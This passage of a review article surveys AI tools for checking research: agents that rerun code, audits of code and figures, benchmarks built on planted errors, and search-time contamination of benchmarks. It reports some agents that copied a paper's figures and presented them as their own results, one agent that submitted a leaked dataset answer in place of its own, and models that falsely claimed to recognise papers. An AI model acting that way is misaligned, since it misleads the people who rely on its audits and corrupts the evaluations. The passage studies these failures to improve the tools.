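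The 85% figure applies to journals with strict rules, and packages usually reproduce only after corrections. Singh and colleagues write that one in five packages reproduces as submitted in the World Bank's own checks. At the American Economic Association, 31 of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts needed no changes to their packages.

In a much larger study, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to rerun 4,452 packages from five leading economics journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%. An article and its appendix can contain hundreds of numbers, and a single discrepancy is enough for a flag, so a flagged article may still be sound. Some of the packages also date from as early as 2000, when fewer journals checked them.

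Schwartz and colleagues also tested 1,908 articles by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such an estimate can be a poor basis for a general conclusion even if it reproduces exactly.

### A reviewer that doesn't run the code

Singh and colleagues cite the audit as a reason to review code for more than reproducibility. Before AI coding tools became available, their World Bank team used checklists for reviews in which about 15 colleagues a quarter checked each other's programs. Singh and colleagues turned these checklists into a "skill" (a reusable set of instructions for an AI agent) with more than 60 checks.

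The review has two phases. In the first, the researcher confirms that the folder holds no confidential data, and the agent reads the code and documentation without running scripts, opening data or changing files. The agent then reports where each problem is, how severe it is, and whether the agent could fix it. A purely mechanical fix gets a "yes", a fix that needs information from the researcher gets "conditional", and a question of judgment, such as how to define the sample, gets a "no". In the second phase, the agent makes only the changes the researcher has approved.

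The skill looks especially for errors that produce no error message. For example, the command `merge m:m` in the statistics program Stata joins two tables even when several rows share an identifier, and it can match the wrong records. Another command deletes rows with duplicate identifiers, keeping whichever row comes first. Code may also compute a different kind of standard error from the one described in its comment, which is supposed to allow for similarities within villages.

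Singh and colleagues put these three errors into a small artificial package, and the skill flagged all of them as high severity. This is more a demonstration than a test, since they knew which errors to plant and had written the checks themselves. The agent also doesn't open the data, so it can point out that a merge is risky but can't establish whether any records were matched wrongly. That depends on whether the identifiers really repeat, which someone has to check in the data.

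### Agents that rerun the authors' code

Agents working alone did badly in the first large comparisons. In a 2025 experiment, Brodeur and co-authors compared human teams, human teams with AI assistance and teams led by AI. The AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of the results, took longer and found fewer errors than the other two groups. The AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over the unassisted ones and tended to find fewer major errors. The experiment used general-purpose models of the time, and the researchers considered 37% a lower bound. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow shows how much the scale has changed since then.

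More capable agents still have to interpret the results of a run. Dong and colleagues built a system to address this problem and used it on 36 accepted papers, with 133 experimental tables and figures, at STAI-X 2026. The conference required authors to resolve any issues before their papers could appear in the proceedings.

Before the agent started, authors filled in a checklist with one row for each table or figure. For each one, they listed the script and command that produced it, the expected output and running time, and how much the results of a rerun might differ. They also stated whether the result could be reproduced fully, partly or not at all, and why. Unlike PaperDoctor, the agent recorded separately whether the code ran, what problems it found and whether the output agreed with the paper. A second agent then judged whether the authors needed to do anything, and a person approved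 every request.

| Outcome of the first check | Results | Author action needed | No action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful | 85 | 17 | 68 |
| Successful | 48 | 3 | 45 |

Almost two thirds of the checks were unsuccessful, but only a fifth of those called for action. A check can fail for reasons that need no action, such as confidential data or a full run that takes longer than the conference can allow. Three of the successful checks also called for action, and a system that tested only whether the code worked would have missed them. After human review, the conference raised 20 issues about ten papers. Their authors responded with fixes, additional material or explanations, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues, although in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result.

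The checklist gives authors some influence over their own audit. Dong and colleagues reran the audit of the ten papers with blank checklists and found that the authors' answers affected which code the agent inspected and whether it asked for corrections. Much of this influence is useful, because authors know which script made which table. But they could also avoid questions about a result by declaring it impossible to reproduce. In an earlier test of an assistant that checked NeurIPS checklists against manuscripts, the same paper got a more favourable evaluation when only the checklist explanations were rewritten.

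Access to the paper can mislead an agent too. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark described by Dong and colleagues, having the PDF made agents slightly more accurate overall. But when missing materials made a reproduction impossible, the agents sometimes copied the number from the paper and reported it as their result. The system Artisan checks for this kind of copying by testing whether an agent computed a value or found it already saved in the repository.

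Audits can also harm authors by wrongly reporting errors. The organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions initiative had to withdraw a claim that a paper was wrong after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

Auditors often can't run a paper's code because the code, the data or the trained model is missing. *Beyond the Text* (2026) started from 188 repositories produced by automated research agents. In 79 of them the dataset or the trained model was unavailable, 10 had no source code and 3 had no report, which left 96. A better grader could not have audited most of the excluded repositories, because it would still have lacked the dataset or the model.

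### The case for reviewing code first

If so much of the evidence is in the code, reviewers could start there, and *Review the Code, Not the Story* proposes rebuilding peer review around this idea. It argues that authors now decide what reviewers see first. They can stress favourable settings and leave out failed experiments, and good writing can make up for weak evidence.

Under the proposal, authors submit their code, data, experiment scripts and baselines (the methods they compare against). They add a short manifest that lists each claim with the script, measure and baselines that support it. The conference or journal uses an AI system to rebuild the software environment, audit the code, run the experiments and then write the document that reviewers read. Authors can correct the code or the manifest, which triggers a new run, but they can't edit the document. People still judge novelty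 and importance and decide whether to accept the paper.

A worked example in the proposal concerns a program that schedules network traffic. The table gives its three claims.

| Claim | What the system finds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces the longest delays under bursty traffic | The script runs with five random seeds, on artificial traffic only | Supported within that scope |
| It keeps throughput steady when data are lost | The script runs with three seeds, but one baseline fails at the highest loss rate | Partly supported |
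| It works in real 5G networks | No script, field data or hardware test | Unsupported |

A reviewer of an ordinary manuscript might accept the third claim as a reasonable remark in the conclusion. Here the reviewer can see immediately that it has no evidence attached.

The proposal also lets the system attempt a limited repair when code doesn't run at first, but the system has to record the failure and log every change. Reviewers can then give less credit to code that runs only after extensive repair by an AI than to code that runs as submitted. This distinction matters because an agent that fills in a missing function from the paper's description has shown that the method can be implemented, but not that the authors implemented it that way. A third of the valid runs in the FactReview test depended on repairs, so the rule could affect many papers. It is hard to decide what counts as extensive.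 Fixing a file path is harmless, as the Institute for Replication assumed, but replacing an outdated library falls somewhere between a harmless fix and an extensive repair because it can change the results.

Some authors can't share their code or data, for reasons such as patient privacy or a commercial licence. The proposal accepts a script that fetches restricted data instead of the data, but the system still needs permission to fetch them. STAI-X allowed demonstrations on artificial data, which show that the program works but don't check the published numbers. If reviewers treated all missing code or data as a weakness, research on sensitive data would be at a disadvantage whatever its quality.

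Computing cost is another obstacle. Training a large model once can exceed a conference's whole budget, and repeating the training with several seeds multiplies the expense. The proposal suggests running a reduced set of tests on expensive experiments and fully rerunning a sample of those experiments. The reduced tests could catch a broken script or a missing baseline, but they might miss a result that appears only at full scale.

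If the system's AI-written document misdescribes the method, three reviewers who read it may all make the same mistake. Today, when they read the manuscript itself, each may misunderstand something different. They could check the document against the code, but it was written to save them that work.

Code audits also don't suit every field. A mathematical proof, a chemical synthesis or a set of interviews may involve no code. In laboratory and field research, even complete code usually covers only the analysis of the measurements, so an audit can confirm that an average is correct but miss a badly calibrated instrument.

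## Tests with known errors in text, figures and mathematics

The human check of AuditOwl could not show how many faults the system had missed, and human reviews list only some of a paper's faults. To count missed faults, researchers need papers with errors they already know about. Some plant errors in existing papers, and others collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake.

Researchers who plant errors in a paper know where each one is and can vary its type and severity. They can also give the grader an unaltered copy of the same paper to see what it flags there. But how realistic the errors are depends on the person or model that wrote them.

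Errors acknowledged by a paper's authors are real but scarce, and *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) cites that scarcity as a reason for a new benchmark. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, searched withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. A first automatic filter left more than 27,000 reports that pointed to a specific place in a paper. They then kept only errors that appeared in papers from 2024 or later, were visible in the paper itself and had been acknowledged by its authors, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. Their collection, SPOT, excludes errors that only code or outside data could reveal, so it can't show what a grader gains from code. People had already found all of these errors, so they may be easier to find than those still unnoticed.

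### The 2025 baseline

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to rewrite passages of papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML so that a key claim no longer held. This produced 713 paper-error pairs. Each model tested returned a ranked list of passages likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its first three 19.2% of the time and among its first ten 39.1% of the time. On the real errors in SPOT, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision.

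Newer systems do much better on similar tests, though part of the improvement comes from changes in measurement. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single call. The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 89.7%. It divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the resulting reports.

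Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the earlier 21.1%, but that figure covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors with four attempts. The newer test also gave credit for any logically equivalent description of an error. The tool searches the web in its last step, so it could in principle have found a public notice describing the error.

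### Errors in citations, numbers and mathematics

The most detailed test so far is by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models they used. Each paper had one unaltered copy and three altered ones. An altered copy normally contained one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics, and one "general" error, such as a conflict between methods and results.

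The errors also came in three degrees of severity. A subtle mathematical error might reverse the sign of a minor term, and a blatant one might make an equation's units absurd. Citation errors ranged from a slightly wrong value to a reversed conclusion. Three language models from different companies voted on whether each review had caught each error. A person checked their decisions for only one paper.

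The table gives the percentage of errors found. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one contained 978 lines of instructions on what to check. All columns except the last are for astrophysics.

| Grader | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total | Machine-learning total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
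| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
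| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 73.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 40.7 | not tested |

With the short prompt, the best and worst models were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields. The long prompt reduced the gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning. Two small models trained on human reviews or for error detection found under 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, their own field.

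The first six rows are single calls to a model without tools. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.7 and could read files, run Python and download papers. With the short prompt, it read the astrophysics PDFs and replied without doing anything else, and it found fewer errors than the same model in a single call. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and beat the single call by 12 points on numbers and 16 on mathematics, the two kinds of error a script can check. On the machine learning papers, which had less to calculate, tools made no significant difference.

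Even with the long prompt, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has to download cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had better prior knowledge of that literature. General knowledge of the field was enough to find 14 of the 45 citation errors there, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics.

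Skepthical's lead in the totals depends on how well the competing model was prompted. When Zubeldia and colleagues shortened the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors in a single call. Both figures are within two percentage points of Skepthical's, which uses several models and tools.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of criticisms of the unaltered copies were clearly false. The main exceptions were the single models with the long prompt, with rates of 11.5% to 22.7% in machine learning. Mathematical criticisms were false most often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general criticisms. However, Skepthical's own mathematics module determined which mathematical criticisms were false, so the comparison of mathematical criticisms may favour Skepthical.

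GPT-5.5 with the short prompt made 131 criticisms of the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers. Only 12 (9%) were clearly false, but that is still almost one per paper.

### Contradictions, small edits and missing text

Teo and colleagues tested whether graders notice when a paper contradicts itself. They made 1,164 altered copies of 257 conference papers, each with one planted contradiction. To measure severity, they used a model to map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on each other. Contradicting a main claim counted as most severe, and severity fell with each step away from that claim in the map.

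Teo and colleagues' system, Multi-Layered Review, found more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. It wrote four reviews of each paper and got credit if any of them caught the contradiction. The two strongest rivals also had several attempts. Part of Multi-Layered Review's lead came from using Claude, while the rivals used OpenAI models. One rival improved considerably when Teo and colleagues switched it to the same Claude model. All the systems found fewer contradictions as severity decreased.

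Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. The best combination, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors in a subset of 24 papers. It found 85.2% of the errors in experimental design and analysis and 83.3% of the false claims, but only 47.3% of the small edits to equations and numbers. GPT-5.5 did much better on mathematics in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models without extended reasoning, which may explain the difference. They also gave credit only if a comment quoted the altered passage.

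Missing text is harder to notice than wrong text, because the reader has no sentence to check. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting important information. He made this set because the models had easily caught a simpler one. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For instance, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions, an omission that a careful reviewer would have asked about.

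In Litvak's test, running the same model three times gave no new findings, while combining different models helped a lot. Nguyen and colleagues also found more errors by pooling six models (83.3%) than by using the best one alone. But pooling also combines the models' false alarms, which neither study counted.

### Looking at a figure and checking it

A grader can discuss a figure fluently without comparing it with the text. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 31 complete papers. In each, a peer reviewer had reported a real conflict between the text and a figure or table. In one paper, a diagram's caption said the third of three setups took text as input, but the diagram showed it taking a photograph.

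The conflicts came from *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers. In that benchmark, models are told that something is wrong and choose among possible answers. Zhang and colleagues instead asked six models for an ordinary review without mentioning any error.

Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the faulty figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the conflict. The 3.3% is probably too high, because language models decided which reviews had succeeded, and when two of the researchers checked 19 of these successes, both confirmed only 10. The reviews mentioned the faulty figures hardly more often than similar figures nearby without the error.

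In a second experiment, the researchers varied what the models received. For some reviews, the models received only the text of the paper, with a placeholder for each figure. For others, they received images of the pages. For a third group, they were also told which figure to examine, but not that anything was wrong with it. The table shows how often the reviews identified the conflict.

| What the model received | Evidence only in the figure (20 papers) | Evidence also in the text (11 papers) |
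|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 6.1% |
| Page images | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| Page images and the name of the figure | 15.8% | 28.8% |

For the 20 papers in the first column, replacing text with page images raised the number of reviews that found the conflict from none to two in 120. Naming the figure raised it to 19. So a model needs the image to find such a conflict, but the image helps little unless something directs the model to it. Neither a general instruction to look for contradictions nor a border around the figure made a clear difference.

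The models couldn't reliably identify which figure to check on their own. When Zhang and colleagues had them choose the three figures or tables most central to the paper's claims and then check those, the success rate was 4.8%. The models included the faulty one in their selection only about a third of the time. A harness could ask about every figure separately, but the researchers did not test that, and each additional question could raise another false alarm.

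The models missed about four in five conflicts even when the right figure was named. Many reviews discussed the correct part of the figure but described a different problem. Poor perception may be one reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures on visual tasks outside science to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

Images help more reliably when the model is told which claim to check. *M2-Verify* (2026) pairs scientific figures with captions and claims, and both the figure and the caption contributed to models' performance. When an error has nothing to do with the figures, adding them can make the model worse at finding it. Son and colleagues tested 48 such errors, and adding images lowered GPT-4.1's recall from 8.4% to 0.5% but raised o3's from 25.7% to 34.6%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may handle mixed input better. No study seems to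 have given a grader the same figures at full and reduced resolution, so it isn't known how much detail is lost when a harness shrinks an image to save tokens.

### Duplicated and altered images

In biology and medicine, a common reason to suspect a paper is that the same image appears as evidence for different experiments, sometimes rotated or cropped. The text may be consistent, so a grader can find the problem only by examining the images.

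*THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 4,054 questions about altered scientific images. Of these, 152 came from real cases in retracted papers, and the researchers made the rest. In the duplication task, models had to say whether one of two image panels reused the other and how it had changed. GPT-5 was the best model overall, but its F1 on this task fell from 38% to 17% as the number of alterations rose from one to three. It recognised the type of forgery in a single image with 53.5% accuracy but was much worse at marking where the forgery was, with an average overlap score of 24% between the areas it marked and the true ones.

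The task is harder in a real paper because nobody tells the grader which two panels to compare, and a paper with 20 panels has 190 possible pairs. SPOT includes 27 real cases of reused or manipulated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of them in four attempts, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best models for mathematics, found none.

These results are for the models' own vision. An agent with a terminal could run an image-matching program on every pair of panels, which would be more promising than looking at them one by one. Neither benchmark tested this, and both used models that are now at least a generation old.

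### How far the results carry over

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones because they don't fit their surroundings. People who read 50 of the contradictions planted by Teo and colleagues found that 34% did not follow smoothly from the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Multi-Layered Review identified just 16% to 26% of the errors in withdrawn papers, depending on how closely its criticism had to match the authors' explanation. Planting alone can't explain the gap between planted and real errors, since most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and some of the explanations were vague.

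Planted errors can also be stranger than real ones, or not errors at all. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of theirs and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not to be errors. A perfect grader might therefore score below 100% on their test. Language models wrote the errors, so the test may also be skewed towards the kinds of mistake that language models detect.

Several of these tests measure only recall, which a grader can raise by objecting to everything. In Litvak's test, the system that found 71 errors made 512 comments on ten papers, and he didn't check how many of the other comments were right. Jayaram and colleagues describe how repeated runs make this worse. If a model raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error each time, a person using ten runs has to read about 100 issues for each one that matters.

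Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured the recall and precision of a checker built on GPT-5. It found 60% of 90 planted errors, and people confirmed 83.2% of the 316 errors it reported in published AI papers. But those 316 came from papers in which the checker had already reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision could be lower on papers with fewer errors.

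As in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, precision also depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a grader gives a warning for 80% of papers with a serious error and for 10% of sound papers. In a test with 500 papers of each kind, it gives 400 correct warnings and 50 false ones, so its precision is 89%. Now suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and only 50 have a serious error. The same grader gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones:

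$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8 \times 50}{0.8 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 950} = \frac{40}{135} \approx 30\%.$$

About seven in ten of the grader's warnings are now wrong, although the grader itself hasn't changed. Finding all 50 errors would raise its precision only to 34%. Wrongly flagging 2% of sound papers instead of 10% would raise it to 68%, even if the grader still missed ten of the 50 errors.

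## When the grader can find the published version or later work

A planted error exists only in the altered copy of a paper, so no web page describes it, but a grader that finds the original can spot the error by comparing the two. A grader can find much more online about a real paper. The 82 manuscripts in the Nature-family study appeared in journals between January 2020 and October 2025, and Kim and colleagues ran their agents in December 2025. By then the published versions and the reviewers' reports had been online for between a few weeks and almost six years. The researchers blocked the publisher's sites because a grader with an open search could have read both.

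### What there is to find

The table lists what a search might turn up about a paper under test, and how each find would probably change the result.

| What the grader finds | What it gives away | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| The published version | What the authors changed after review | Raises recall if the grader compares the versions, lowers it if the grader reads only the new one |
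| The reviewers' reports | The criticisms that the test counts as right answers | Raises recall, and usually precision |
| News of acceptance | The verdict | Raises the score |
| A retraction notice | That the paper has a serious fault, and often which one | Lowers the score and raises recall of that fault |
| A correction | One error and how to fix it | Raises recall of that error, and may make the rest of the paper look sound |
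| A later paper that confirms the result | That the result held up | Raises the score and discourages reasonable doubts |
| A later paper that refutes the result | A weakness that nobody may have known about | Lowers the score and adds criticisms that experts may mark as wrong |

Access to the published version can raise or lower a grader's recall. Suppose reviewers asked for a control experiment and the authors added it. Comparing the two versions shows that the control was missing from the manuscript and that someone thought it important. But a grader that reads only the published version may treat the control as if it had always been there and drop a correct criticism of the manuscript.

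A grader with web search can look up a paper's retraction notice instead of finding the error itself. In a test that mixes retracted papers with sound ones, a program that searched for notices and read nothing else could get nearly every paper right. Any collection of acknowledged errors, such as SPOT, carries this risk because someone has already described every error in it publicly.

The evidence that news of acceptance raises scores is indirect. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) cites work by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which language models gave higher ratings to economics papers from more prestigious journals. Those journals may publish better papers, but some of the models also rated a paper higher when the researchers attributed it to prominent authors or institutions. A verdict may also affect the criticisms a model makes. *Same Papers, Different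 Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) cites a finding by Preiss and Yang that giving a language model a score changes the evidence it presents in its review.

The reviewers' reports do the most damage to a test of recall, because they are its answer key. Take a hypothetical manuscript with ten valid expert criticisms. A grader finds three of them unaided, but nine when its search turns up the reports. If that happens in 20% of runs, its measured recall is

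$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$$

instead of 0.30. The inflation is the share of affected runs multiplied by the gain in those runs, here $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. A rival grader that never finds the reports and has a recall of 0.38 is better at reviewing, but it would rank lower.

A limit on the length of the review hides part of this effect. If the grader may write only five criticisms, it can match at most five of the ten even when it can read the reports, and the average falls to 0.34. Precision doesn't reveal the problem either, because copied expert criticisms are mostly right and the grader seems to have improved on both measures.

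### Manuscripts faulted with later papers

In the study by Kim and colleagues, blocking the publisher's sites did not keep out other later work. In nine of the 260 comments about weaknesses, scientists objected that a criticism relied on evidence newer than the manuscript. Comments were optional, so there may have been more such cases.

One concerned a 2022 manuscript that used a neural network to represent a wavefunction, the mathematical description of a system of electrons. The authors tested it on the homogeneous electron gas, a simplified model of the electrons in a metal. They reported an error below 1% relative to backflow diffusion Monte Carlo, an established method, over a wide range of densities, and said their network outperformed many traditional methods. Claude Opus 4.5 replied that a 2024 paper by Pescia and colleagues had compared the two methods for 54 electrons and found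 no improvement across the full range of densities.

The scientist who rated this criticism thought its claims were "actually fine" but marked it incorrect because the paper it relied on came out two years after the manuscript. By the standards of 2022, the results were good. The scientist agreed that the authors should explain what they meant by improving on the state of the art, but a grader could have asked for that without relying on a later paper.

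The other case is less obvious. PolyBERT is a language model that turns a polymer's chemical structure into a fingerprint of 600 numbers, from which a second network predicts the polymer's properties. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the authors had left the fingerprints fixed, when established practice is to keep training the language model on the prediction task. The scientist replied that "PolyBERT was very early", and the practice did become established only afterwards.

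A date check would catch the first criticism because it cites a 2024 paper. The second, as printed, quotes only the manuscript. The standard it applies may have come from the model's training, in which case restricting the search would not have prevented the criticism.

Kim and colleagues regard these cases as an artifact of testing on papers that are already published, and argue that a grader in real use would have no later evidence to cite. This is mostly true, but they give a median of 100 to 160 days from submission to publication at major journals, which is long enough for a relevant paper to appear while a manuscript is under review.

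The artifact matters for measurement, however, because nearly all the tests use old papers. A criticism like the one about wavefunctions counts as an error, so the grader's correctness looks worse than it would on a new manuscript. This penalty also changes over time, because a model released next year will have more information about what happened after 2022, while the papers in the benchmark stay the same. If a later study confirmed a surprising result, the grader may make the opposite mistake and leave out a doubt that was reasonable at the time. That mistake goes unrecorded, because no scientist will comment on a missing criticism.

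Whether later literature counts for or against a grader also depends on who judges the grader. *ScholarPeer* (2026) presents a grader that searches the literature. It includes a summary of the grader's advantages, which a language model wrote from an AI judge's reasoning. One advantage listed is that the grader names relevant works the authors left out, "often published within the same year". Some of those works may have come out after the authors submitted. The scientist who rated the wavefunction criticism would have marked a criticism for leaving out later work as wrong.

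### What a model knows with search off

Turning off the search tool doesn't remove what a model learned in training. If a model was trained after a paper appeared, its training data may include the paper, the decision on it, or both. Studies from 2026 suggest that some models recognise many papers but seldom recall the decisions on them.

Guo gave models only the titles of 60 papers that had already been through ICLR 2026, with web search disabled. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 and named every first author correctly. Neither claimed to recognise any of 20 invented titles. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60 real titles, so the risk that a grader will recognise a paper varies greatly between models.

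Whether Opus 5.5 recognised a paper also helps predict the conference's decision. It recognised 10 of the 15 papers that the conference chose for talks and 8 of the 15 it accepted as posters, but only 6 of 15 rejected papers and 4 of 15 withdrawn ones. A program that accepted every paper Opus 5.5 recognised and rejected the rest would have been right about 38 of the 60 (63%) without reading any of them. Opus 5.5 does not seem to have made its decisions this way. It accepted 5 of the 14 papers that it said in its reviews it recognised, the same number that Guo predicted from how it treated other papers with the same decisions.

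An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognised, when Guo expected about five. It was not recalling decisions, because three of the 11 had been rejected and one withdrawn. When asked about the same papers in a separate session, it recognised none. It also said it recognised 19 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and accepted 15 of them, though all 19 first appeared three to nine months after the model's release. A grader's statement that it recognises a paper is therefore poor evidence that it remembers the paper. The model may be more likely to say it recognises papers that it rates highly.

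Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, tested memory of decisions more directly. They trained models to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, and checked whether GPT-5.5, one of the models they compared against, was recalling decisions instead of predicting them. Given a title, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember the decision for 30% of the ICLR 2025 papers but only 7% of those from 2026, which fits with its training data ending in December 2025. These claimed memories were unreliable. It answered "accept" for 65% of the ICLR papers it claimed to remember, and its balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 44%, no better than guessing. It was also no more accurate at judging the papers it recognised than the others. The test covered 200 papers from each of two collections, so it could have missed a small effect.

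Referee reports in finance are confidential, so a model can have memorized less about the papers. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o score papers from 2024 conferences, then checked which ones appeared in three leading journals within two years. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, before the first of those conferences. Asked whether each paper had been published, GPT-4o responded that it did not know for 90% of them, even when given the authors' names. The newer GPT-5 named the journals of two papers that had been submitted or put online before its training cutoff, and the researchers excluded both.

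The pattern of scores is also evidence against the models relying on memory. In both models, higher correctness scores were associated with publication, but originality and significance scores were not. A model that remembered seeing a paper in a top journal would probably have rated it higher on all three.

These tests check whether a model knows a manuscript's authors, decision and journal. As the PolyBERT case shows, they can miss a model that applies a 2025 standard to a 2022 manuscript without recognising the manuscript.

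The file can also reveal that a paper was accepted, even if the grader doesn't search the web or remember the paper. Accepted papers often exist online only in their final form, with the conference's formatting and the authors' names. Konan and colleagues left out ICLR 2024 because its accepted papers were available only in that form. For other years they used the last anonymous version, which sometimes has coloured text marking the authors' changes after review. Lu and colleagues took their papers from conference programmes because SSRN, a repository for working papers, provides only the latest version. A tester who downloads a paper from such a site may get the revised version without realising it.

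### Measured contamination in question answering

Outside peer review, researchers have measured how often agents find the answers to a test while taking it. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) first described this problem, now usually called search-time contamination, in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. It occurs when an agent's search returns material that derives from the test and contains clues to the answer.

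They tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset, and submitted the one it had found.

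On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and another's was 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. On GPQA, the agents had been no more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, but the rerun showed an effect for one agent. Comparing accuracy on different questions can therefore hide the effect of contamination as well as exaggerate it.

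If the 15% means percentage points, then by the rule from the recall example, the score on the whole exam is inflated by about half a point ($0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5$). That is small, but leading models are sometimes less than a point apart.

Checking for a match with Hugging Face misses answers on other sites, and a match doesn't show that the agent saw an answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) separated three levels of leakage and built a detector for each.

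| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A link to a page about the test or to a site that hosts such questions | Matching the web address against a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the wording or source of the question, but no answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text the page shares with the question, relative to the question's length |
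| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Having a language model check that the exact question appears together with the right answer |

On a sample that people had labelled, the third detector found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms.

Wang and colleagues ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. Leakage was worst in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions from 2022 that many websites have copied. The agent retrieved the answers to 507 of the set's 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter. Finding the answer reliably helped the agent, but finding a link or the question's text did not. When the agent found an answer without first triggering the question-context detector, its accuracy was 95.7% on MedQA, 97.5% on MedMCQA and 96.9% on the medical part of MMLU.

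On MedXpertQA, a harder set with ten options per question, the corresponding accuracy was 72.7%. This contradicts the paper's summary, which gives more than 95% regardless of difficulty. But the agent answered only 22 such questions and got 16 right, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 52% to 87%. The 72.7% is still well above the agent's 40.6% on the whole set. An agent can find the answer and still choose the wrong option, partly because websites sometimes list the options in a different order.

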